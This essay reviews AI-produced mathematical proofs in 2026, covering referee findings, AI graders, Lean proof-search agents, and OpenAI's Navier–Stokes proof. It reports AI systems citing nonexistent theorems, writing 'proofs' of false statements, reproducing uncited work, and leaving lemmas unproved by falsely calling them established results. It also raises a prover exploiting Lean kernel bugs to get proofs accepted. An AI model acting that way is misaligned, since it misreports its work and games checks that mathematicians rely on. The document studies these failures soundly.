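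Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the experts who checked the model's solution could have found a counterexample themselves in about the time they spent reading and thinking about it. But without the model's claim, nobody would have assembled them or told them to look for a counterexample, so in her view the proof mainly helped by directing expert attention to the right place. She also warned that the success doesn't show how often AI systems had claimed proofs that were wrong, and that in many cases it would be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

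### Errors that referees are not used to

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the referees repeatedly described AI solutions that handled routine steps in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. In the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. In another rejected solution, the same model stated that a property held everywhere when the cited result proved it only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the mistake.

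Human authors skip steps too, and a false one-sentence step by Voevodsky and Kapranov survived for decades. But a human author usually skips what seems routine and dwells on what was hard to prove, so the length of a passage helps a referee find the difficult parts. In these AI solutions, length was an unreliable guide. Referees of human-written proofs also seldom have to consider that a cited theorem might not exist, and checking every citation in an AI-written proof adds to the reading. The AI systems did state that several of the rejected solutions were incomplete, including one for the heat-equation problem and one that made real progress on Guth's problem.

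In the Erdős study, 50 of the 63 technically correct solutions were worthless because they misread the problem. Aletheia often took a technical term in a valid sense that was not the intended one, and some problems were flawed as written because of a copying error or a misstatement by Erdős. The resulting questions were often trivial. A human specialist who solved a decades-old problem in a few lines would probably suspect a misreading and go back to the source, so referees of human-written papers rarely have to ask whether a paper proves the theorem stated in its title. Jaffe and Quinn's labels would not help here, because the solution is a valid proof of a different statement.

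The last kind of error is presenting known work as new. For a problem about paper Möbius bands, three AI systems adapted a recent proof by Richard Schwartz. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, down to the labels *B*, *T*, *D* and *H*, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper immediately for this, but the solution passed because the mathematics was right. Feng and colleagues call the risk "subconscious plagiarism", since a model can reproduce something from its training text without any record of its source.

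Human mathematicians also rediscover each other's results, as Weierstrass did with uniform convergence. But Wood explained that when a human author does not cite closely related work, colleagues assume the author did not know it, because professional norms require citing influences. Nobody can assume that of a model trained on most of the literature. She found that the unit-distance proof, too, lacked appropriate references. Proof assistants do not detect missing references or misread questions, so both problems remain when machines check the logic.

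Feng and colleagues concluded that people should write mathematics papers even when the AI's argument is entirely correct, because only a person can be accountable for the mathematics and the attributions. Under that rule, somebody has to do all the reading described above before a result appears, so the number of people willing to do it limits how many results are published.

### AI systems as graders

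Another AI system can do some of that reading, though it also accepts flawed proofs. Aletheia's verifier reduced 700 answers to 212, which made the Erdős study feasible, but more than two thirds of the graded candidates it accepted were fundamentally flawed. *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level lemmas, reports a better result with newer models. Expert mathematicians read 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted and found 67% to 83% of them correct, depending on the model. The judge also tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that human readers would ignore.

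These percentages depend both on how often a grader passes wrong proofs and on how many of the proofs were correct to begin with. Suppose a grader passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in five. If 50 proofs out of 100 are correct, it also passes 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the proofs it passes are correct. If only 10 are correct, as might happen with open problems, it also passes 18 wrong ones, and the figure drops to 36%. The same grader therefore looks good on lemmas and bad on open problems, where people most need it.

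In the harder case, another grader with the same error rate would cut the 18 wrong proofs to about 4 if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, and 74% of the remaining proofs would be sound. If it made the same mistakes, it would remove none of the 18.

Some evidence suggests that AI graders share mistakes with the models that write the proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested ProofGrader, a grading program built on OpenAI's o3 model. It made errors on 28.9% of the solutions that o3 wrote, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of those from two other sources. The difference is modest, and o3's solutions may have been harder to grade. ProofGrader also tended to treat a fatal gap as a missing justification and give partial credit to a proof whose method had failed, which is dangerous because AI solutions often go wrong at the hardest step.

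The most worrying examples come from *QEDBENCH* (2026), whose tests included some false statements presented as theorems to prove. Some models invented facts to prove them. One claimed that the polynomials in two variables *x* and *y* form a principal ideal domain. This is false because no single polynomial generates the same ideal as *x* and *y* together. Such a polynomial would have to divide both *x* and *y*, so it would be a nonzero constant, which generates every polynomial, while *x* and *y* do not. Nearly every leading AI judge still gave such proofs 0.9 out of 1. When other models found a counterexample to a false claim, judges marked them down for not proving what the question asked.

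In these cases, the producer and the grader both wrongly assumed that the question was sound. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the strongest model produced "proofs" of false theorems about 29% of the time. It argues that verification must come from a source that does not accept a proof merely because it agrees with the prover, such as the kernel of a proof assistant. Human referees also meet this condition if they know the subject well enough to doubt the question.

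AI graders can still be useful for choosing what people should read first, but they are less reliable at explaining what is wrong. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory questions, human experts classed the errors on one topic mainly as invented facts, while the AI judge attributed them to the choice of algorithm, perhaps because it had missed subtle mistakes in the definitions. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues wrote in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) that checking even olympiad proofs still depended mainly on experts.

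## 2026: machine checking at scale, and what it leaves to people

Most of the AI-written solutions that people graded in the Erdős study were wrong, and someone had to read each one to find out. If an AI system writes its proofs in Lean, Lean rejects the wrong ones before anyone reads them and reports where each attempt failed, so the system can repair it. By 2026 several groups were using this process on hundreds of open problems at once.

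### How the loop works

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind. A person gives it a Lean file that states a theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The basic version works like this:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, works on the problem in prose and edits the file.
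2. Lean compiles the file after each edit. If a step fails, the model receives the error message and edits again.
3. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.
4. Once no `sorry` remains, a separate program called SafeVerify confirms that the model has not altered the theorem or added an axiom.

The stronger version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, an older system that Google DeepMind trained on olympiad problems. Several copies of the model share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean does not measure how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so a cheaper model ranks the proofs, and the copies mostly continue from the highest-ranked ones.

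Erdős problem 125 is an example of this loop. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers. The agent guessed that they do not and split the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the fourth, which contained the main difficulty. The model then split that lemma into three smaller ones, starting with the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together, and AlphaProof proved them all.

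The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 illustrate the idea. The largest number below 243 in the first set is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, and the largest below 256 in the second is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. These add up to 206, and any sum that uses a larger number from either set is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. The agent's proof uses closer matches between larger powers to thin out the sums further.

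### Nine problems out of 353

Google DeepMind ran the stronger agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, an open collection it maintains. The agent proved nine, and each cost a few hundred dollars in computing. It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems. The agent clearly resolved four of the problems. Two remain open because it proved only some parts or a variant, and the answer to the seventh depends on what one word means. The cost per problem leaves out the 344 failures, each of which could run for up to 3,000 sessions.

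Afterwards Tsoukalas and colleagues ran simpler agents on the nine statements. The basic agent solved all of them. The stronger agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The team had picked these statements because the stronger agent had already solved them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. AlphaProof on its own and basic agents built on smaller language models solved none of the nine.

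A later test also favoured simple agents. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave newer models a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget, with a limit of $50 for each of the same 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, compared with 44 for Google DeepMind's agent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Google DeepMind's team checked by hand that its 44 statements were correct translations, while Adamczewski used the statements as he found them. He thinks some are probably mistranslated, which would tend to make them easier. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians.

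Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős*. If a person settled any one of them, the result would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

| Test | Attempted | Settled | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per success |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | 492 | 44 | About $10 per success |
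| Adamczewski, OEIS (Claude Opus 4.8) | 492 | 147 | About $10 per success |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, Erdős conjectures (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | $218 and $247 for the two successes |

GPT-6 Astra settled two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in a run that cost about $20,000 including failed attempts, or $10,000 per success. Four other models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five conjectures, for more than $220,000. One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931.

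These are low success rates, but a failure in Lean uses only computing time. In the Erdős study of prose proofs, people graded 200 candidates to find 13 that answered the intended question, whereas nobody had to read GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined some of their own agent's failures and found faults that the First Proof referees would have recognised. The agent often packed the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when its instructions forbade this. It also left lemmas unproved on the grounds that they were established results, but the team found that no such results existed. A tired referee could miss either fault in a prose proof, but in Lean each one leaves a `sorry` that a program can find.

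### Formalizing proofs that already exist

The same kind of loop can translate a known proof. Math, Inc. built an agent called Gauss to do this. The company's *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025) reports that Gauss completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, after three weeks. The result was about 25,000 lines of code.

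Its next target was sphere packing. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that she and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalize the proof in March 2024. Their team wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan of the argument, and worked through it in Lean. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss helped to finish the eight-dimensional case in five days, then spent two weeks on the larger proof for 24 dimensions. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company gave Gauss only the published paper for the 24-dimensional proof.

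The released code for both proofs is about 200,000 lines long. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) notes that Gauss cut it from a peak of 500,000.

Mathematicians raised several objections, though none disputed that the proofs were correct. One objection was about credit. Jeremy Avigad wrote in a preprint that Gauss had relied on almost two years of planning and creative work, mostly by early-career researchers. A commenter quoted the preprint under salkahfi's post *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). The human team's account on the Lean community website says that Math, Inc. filled 30 gaps for them and then stopped getting in touch, and that they learned why more than two months later. The team had meant part of the work to become an undergraduate's thesis. Poiroux conceded that the company had not fully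 considered the consequences.

Outsiders also could not tell how much of the work people had done. On the forum where Macbeth and Eckl had discussed Quinn's article, Eric Wieser asked Poiroux for the history of the code. Poiroux identified the version Gauss had started from and said he could share nothing more.

Adding such code to mathlib, Lean's shared library, is harder than proving it correct. The vendor site OwnYourAI says in a summary of the eight-dimensional project that AI-written proofs have problems with quality and reusability, and that people have to refine them before they fit an established library. Mathlib's reviewers want one general definition of each concept, whereas Gauss only needed definitions that would finish its proof. Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn, in seminar slides on mathlib's growth, counts 53 reviewers, 26 of whom can accept contributions, for a library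 of about two million lines. Adding 200,000 lines would enlarge the library by a tenth, which is about 7,700 new lines for each person who can accept them. But if the code stays outside the library, it will be harder for other projects to build on, and they may have to prove the same lemmas again.

AI systems have also formalized proofs that other AI systems helped to find. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent that formalized all seven target theorems from two AI-assisted papers on Erdős problems. One was a solution by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's prose-writing agent. *LeanMarathon* argues that the formal version is what guarantees the correctness of such proofs. This is reasonable for work whose mistakes do not show in the writing, provided someone also checks that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims.

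### Ten results and twelve statements

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems, all produced by an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, took this to be the cost per problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model failed to solve, so the success rate is unknown.

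The manuscripts fill 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that a file in the release lists twelve main theorems, with each one's location in the code and the axioms it uses. Someone who trusts Lean can therefore read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. In May, nine mathematicians worked through the unit-distance proof. noze argues that checking with Lean takes far less work for every result after the first.

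That is true of checking the logic, but the nine mathematicians also simplified the argument, which a Lean proof does not do. The twelve statements differ in how much a reader must read to check them. One concerns an old puzzle about groups of people in which every pair is linked by one of *k* colours. It settles how fast the group size needed to guarantee three people all linked by the same colour grows with *k*. A reader needs only whole numbers and colours to follow it. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. To check that statement, a reader has to follow the Lean definitions of the groups and algebras, and the definitions those depend on.

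OpenAI released the proofs with the review status "agent-reviewed". It took responsibility for their correctness, but peer review had not begun when it published them.

### What a reader still has to check

Someone who receives a Lean proof of an important result can skip the proof, but has four other things to check:

1. Read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in prose.
2. Read the definitions it uses, down to those in mathlib, and test them on simple examples.
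3. List the axioms on which the theorem depends.
4. Run the proof again, in a current version of Lean and in a second checker.

A famous example shows how much can depend on the first check. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagined a conversation in which a mathematician asks a computer about evenly spaced numbers, and Kontorovich reprints it. The mathematician wants to know whether any set containing a fixed share δ of the numbers from 1 to *N* must include three evenly spaced ones, *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, once *N* is large enough. In Lean, the question could look like this:

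```
theorem evenly_spaced (δ : ℝ) (hδ : 0 < δ) :
    ∃ N₀ : ℕ, ∀ N ≥ N₀, ∀ A ⊆ Finset.Icc 1 N, δ * N ≤ A.card →
      ∃ a d : ℕ, a ∈ A ∧ a + d ∈ A ∧ a + 2 * d ∈ A
```

`Finset.Icc 1 N` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to *N*, and `A.card` is the number of members of *A*. The statement matches the question almost word for word, but it has a proof that says nothing about spacing:

- Choose *N₀* = 1, so that *N* is at least 1 and δ*N* is greater than zero.
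- *A* has at least δ*N* members, so it has at least one. Call it *a*.
- Choose *d* = 0. Then *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d* are all the same number, and it is in *A*.

The set {1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14} contains more than half of the numbers from 1 to 14 but no three evenly spaced numbers. The theorem still holds for this set because 1, 1 and 1 count as evenly spaced under its statement. Adding the condition `0 < d ∧` after the comma in the last line fixes the statement. The short proof then fails, since it would have to show that 0 is less than 0. Klaus Roth proved the corrected theorem in 1953. Lean would accept either theorem with a valid proof, so a report that "Lean has verified the result" doesn't show which one was proved.

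Mistakes like this are common in practice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection that supplied the Erdős statements. It held 7,559 statements, and its contributors had corrected 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. In at least 83% of those cases, the English was accurate and explicit, and the error came from the translation. The English can also be incomplete. Problem 978 originally asked whether certain polynomials take infinitely many values that are not divisible by high powers. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed several extra conditions. Without one of them, the same high power could divide every value, making the answer trivially no.

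Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Their agent settled a question from Ben Green's list of open problems for real-valued functions, but Green told them he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent could not immediately settle that version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the agent then proved that it worked.

Definitions can cause trouble even when the statement looks right. Erdős problem 741 asks, in part, about splitting a set while keeping a property called positive density. A set's density is the share of whole numbers up to *N* that belong to it as *N* grows, but this share may never settle on one value. For numbers with an odd number of digits, the share is 100% up to 9, about 9% up to 99 and about 91% up to 999, and it keeps swinging. Mathematicians therefore also use an upper density, the highest level to which the share keeps returning, and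 a lower density, the lowest. Google DeepMind's agent answered no for ordinary density and yes for upper density. The question for lower density is still open.

Google DeepMind checked its definitions of OEIS sequences by making the agent first prove that each one gave the correct initial terms. The Formal Conjectures collection includes 2,144 small test statements for the same purpose. Its maintainers also run AI provers on it regularly, and when a prover settles an open problem, they usually find that the formal statement was wrong. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard conjecture is therefore a reason to recheck the statement.

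Checking the axioms is easier, since one command lists them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, and a `sorry` appears as a fourth. Using `native_decide` also adds one, because it hands a calculation to Lean's compiler instead of the kernel. Someone dishonest can make the compiler run code that differs from the definitions. noze found that OpenAI's main files used neither `sorry` nor `native_decide` and relied only on the three standard axioms.

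The last item is the checker itself. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The code, written with help from AI tools, exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's own account, records that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of a contradiction. Once a kernel accepts a contradiction, it can be used to prove anything, including every open conjecture and its negation. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

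Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false disproof also passed a second, independent checker, Nanoda. Release notes from Lean (2026) explain that Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's work showed that one proof could exploit that bug and a different one in Nanoda at once. The kernel bug also got past Comparator, a tool that rechecks suspicious proofs in isolation against a trusted copy of the theorem.

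Another kernel bug had come to light the week before. According to notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Comparator was not vulnerable to it. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presented a few nonsensical lines that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as a proof of the theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

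These bugs do not make Lean less reliable than referees. People had to go looking for them, often with AI help, and after a fix anyone can rerun old proofs on the corrected version, whereas nobody can rerun the seminars that missed Voevodsky's false lemma. But the bugs matter more for AI-written proofs than for Hales's, since a system trained to get proofs accepted might find such a bug and use it. A second checker helps because the same file then has to get past two programs. Two checkers can disagree even about honest submissions. When Adamczewski ran Claude's 147 OEIS results through Comparator, the program rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect.

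Checking a proof does not establish that its result is new. In January 2026 Harmonic's system Aristotle formalized GPT-5.2 Pro's proofs of several Erdős problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that some of these problems already had published solutions. The registry Palomar separates the different judgements. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Comparator checks the proof, an AI model compares the formal statement with its prose description, and experts judge novelty and importance separately.

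### Hours against decades

After Gauss finished the sphere-packing proofs, Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious* described them as more certain than referees, or even large teams of specialists, could make them unaided. That is fair for the individual steps of a 200,000-line proof. A bolder claim is that machine checking now does in hours what took rigorization decades.

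Flyspeck took 11 years to formalize Hales's proof, while Gauss took two weeks to formalize the 24-dimensional one. The loop can also help mathematicians correct their definitions faster. Cauchy took 27 years to answer Abel's exception to his theorem. With problems 125 and 741, the agent proved something about one kind of density, people saw that another kind was intended, and the agent solved the amended version, all within a single project. In both cases, an unexpected result exposed a vague term and someone then made it exact. People still had to notice the mismatch and choose the new wording.

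But the short times don't include work that people had done earlier. The five days for eight dimensions followed almost two years of planning, and Gauss could draw on mathlib, a library that volunteers had been building since 2017. Where mathlib is thin, the loop does much worse. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agent's successes were concentrated in fields like combinatorics and number theory, where mathlib is mature. Adamczewski and Bloom had to leave out problems that they could not state with mathlib's definitions or short additions to them.

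Rigorization also changed what mathematicians could do for themselves. Weierstrass's students learned to recognise when a limit was safe, and could apply this to problems he had never seen. A Lean file does not teach this by itself, though people can learn from it with effort. Some of Google DeepMind's collaborators said that even failed attempts helped them understand a problem, because the file showed exactly which steps were missing. Bloom found GPT-6 Astra's solution to problem 1 easier to understand after he recast it in terms of lattices, which the unit-distance proof also uses. He and Adamczewski write that nobody has yet properly "digested" the five new proofs. Bloom has written informal explanations of them, which the two describe as placeholders until experts produce full papers.

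## September 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. An unreleased AI system had found the proof, and the company published it both as a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical prose and as a proof in Lean. Mathematicians soon accepted the theorem because the Lean version compiled, but they struggled to learn anything from the paper. In October three mathematicians showed that the two versions argue differently in places, so the Lean check does not cover everything in the paper.

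### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and *p* is its pressure, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The terms on the right are viscosity (internal friction, which smooths out the motion), pressure differences, and an outside force *f*. A second equation keeps the density constant.

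Nobody knew whether a fluid's motion that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Statements A and B say that the motion stays smooth when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite.

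The force may seem to make the problem easy, since one can choose any motion that blows up and solve the equation for *f*. But the *f* that results usually blows up too. The simpler equation *dy*/*dt* = *y*² + *f* has the same difficulty:

- Take *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.99, *dy*/*dt* and *y*² are both 10,000. They cancel exactly, then and at every other time, so *f* = 0.
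- Take *y* = 2/(1 − *t*) instead. At *t* = 0.99, *dy*/*dt* is 20,000 and *y*² is 40,000, so *f* has to be −20,000, and it becomes infinite along with *y*.

OpenAI's system had to find a fluid motion like the first case, in which the terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

Much of the strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, so their results did not solve the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, called the two men the heroes of the story.

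### Four and a half days

According to OpenAI, its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different statements to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others, so people steered the search even though agents found the proof.

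The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes), or roughly 780 million for each page of the final paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) priced the work at $6 million to $10 million, using OpenAI's rates for its best public model. GPT-6 Astra, a different model from the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version.

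OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after a related one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who would announce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The pair had worked on similar problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI recognises that they were first to solve the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster said the company had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would have recognised the pair's priority. In The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), Buckmaster said he had asked whether the company had trained its model on the Codex sessions that held the pair's drafts, and had received no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its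 release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof whether the model learned from the pair's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) pointed out that this problem affects anyone who uses a company's AI tools on unpublished research.

### Acceptance by December 2026

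Two weeks after the release, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct, because the Lean code had compiled. People still had to confirm that the theorem at the top of the Lean file was the one the Clay Institute had asked about. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who co-wrote the October critique, thinks the theorem is the right one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

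Experts had confirmation that the details of the Navier–Stokes proof were correct before they understood its ideas, which they were still trying to follow at the end of October. With Wiles's proof, the main ideas convinced them before they could check the details.

The Clay Institute's prize rules require that a correct solution be published in a recognised outlet, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The earliest possible award would therefore be in late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. Discussing the Riemann hypothesis, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as quoted by IBTimes. The rules assume that mathematicians come to accept a proof by studying it for two years. They do not specify whether acceptance counts when it rests on a machine check and hardly anyone can follow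 the argument.

Statement C also leaves part of the original question open, because a breakdown caused by a smooth force does not show that a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when they posted the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

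### A wrong proof that passes

An AI system can formalize a proof in two senses. It can look for any Lean proof of the theorem, using the written argument as a guide, or it can translate the argument itself, step by step. Lean can confirm only that the first task has succeeded. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, begin with a small example of the difference. The theorem is that

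*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this false proof: −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative.

The factorization is wrong. At *x* = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but the factorization gives −1 × 1 = −1. The last step is also wrong, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The double root is 1, so the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* ≥ −1, so the theorem is still true.

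Bastounis and colleagues asked the chatbot to write the false argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the correct roots. Such a proof can look like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The second line states the factorization, and `ring` proves it by multiplying out both sides. If the line contained the false factorization, `ring` would fail and Lean would report an error. An AI system that must produce compiling code therefore has to abandon the false step. Someone who saw only the written argument and knew that Lean had accepted the proof would think Lean had confirmed the argument.

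A correct argument can also change when it is translated into Lean. If *A* is a symmetric table of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of *A*² is never negative. The written proof switches to a coordinate system in which all entries of *A* off the diagonal are zero, then adds the squares of the diagonal entries. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the switch and adds the squares of all the original entries. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1), the diagonal entries become √5 and −√5 after the switch, so the written proof adds 5 + 5, while the Lean proof adds 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both give 10. The change does no harm here, but Lean has checked a different proof from the written one.

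### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper starts with a function *F* of two variables that repeats in both directions and has average zero. It recovers the function φ whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*, then bounds φ and its derivatives up to order *m* in terms of *F* and its derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

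The reason is how each version adds up waves. A repeating function is a sum of waves, one for each pair *k* of whole numbers, and |*k*| measures how fast a wave oscillates.

- If *F* has *m* + 4 derivatives of limited size, each wave's size is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴.
- Recovering φ from *F* can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|.
- Taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by a further |*k*|ᵐ. The result is at most a constant times 1/|*k*|³.

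Up to a constant factor, *n* waves have |*k*| close to *n*, so together they contribute about *n* × 1/*n*³ = 1/*n*². The sum of 1/*n*² over all *n* is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. Three would leave 1/*n*, whose sum is infinite. The Lean proof needs a fifth derivative because it uses a cruder estimate that leaves 1/|*k*|⁴.

The Lean theorem does not establish the paper's stronger bound. The calculation above suggests that the paper is right, and a specialist could confirm this quickly. Using a fifth derivative also adds little difficulty, because *F* has derivatives of every order. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, but that conclusion rests on the calculation, not on Lean.

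Bastounis and colleagues also compared a bound on the pressure near the end of the proof. The paper and the Lean proof split the expression differently and use different standard inequalities, and the Lean bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound lacks. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The researchers expect more mismatches in this proof and in the Euler proof that OpenAI released at the same time, which they have examined only briefly.

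They attribute the mismatches to the loop that AI systems use to formalize, which ends as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the fixed statement, without comparing that proof with the original. If the written proof contains an error, the loop can only succeed by departing from it. Writing the paper from the finished Lean proof would still require someone to check the translation, but mistakes in the prose would then affect only the explanation of a proof that Lean had already accepted.

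Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right, but argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. Hales and colleagues made the same distinction between the theorem and the written proof for the Kepler conjecture, but they knew where their formal proof departed from the original. Readers of OpenAI's release had to find the differences on their own.

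OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. This is consistent with its description of the files it released as Lean versions of the paper's "results", since the same results can be proved by a different argument. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one. At a meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

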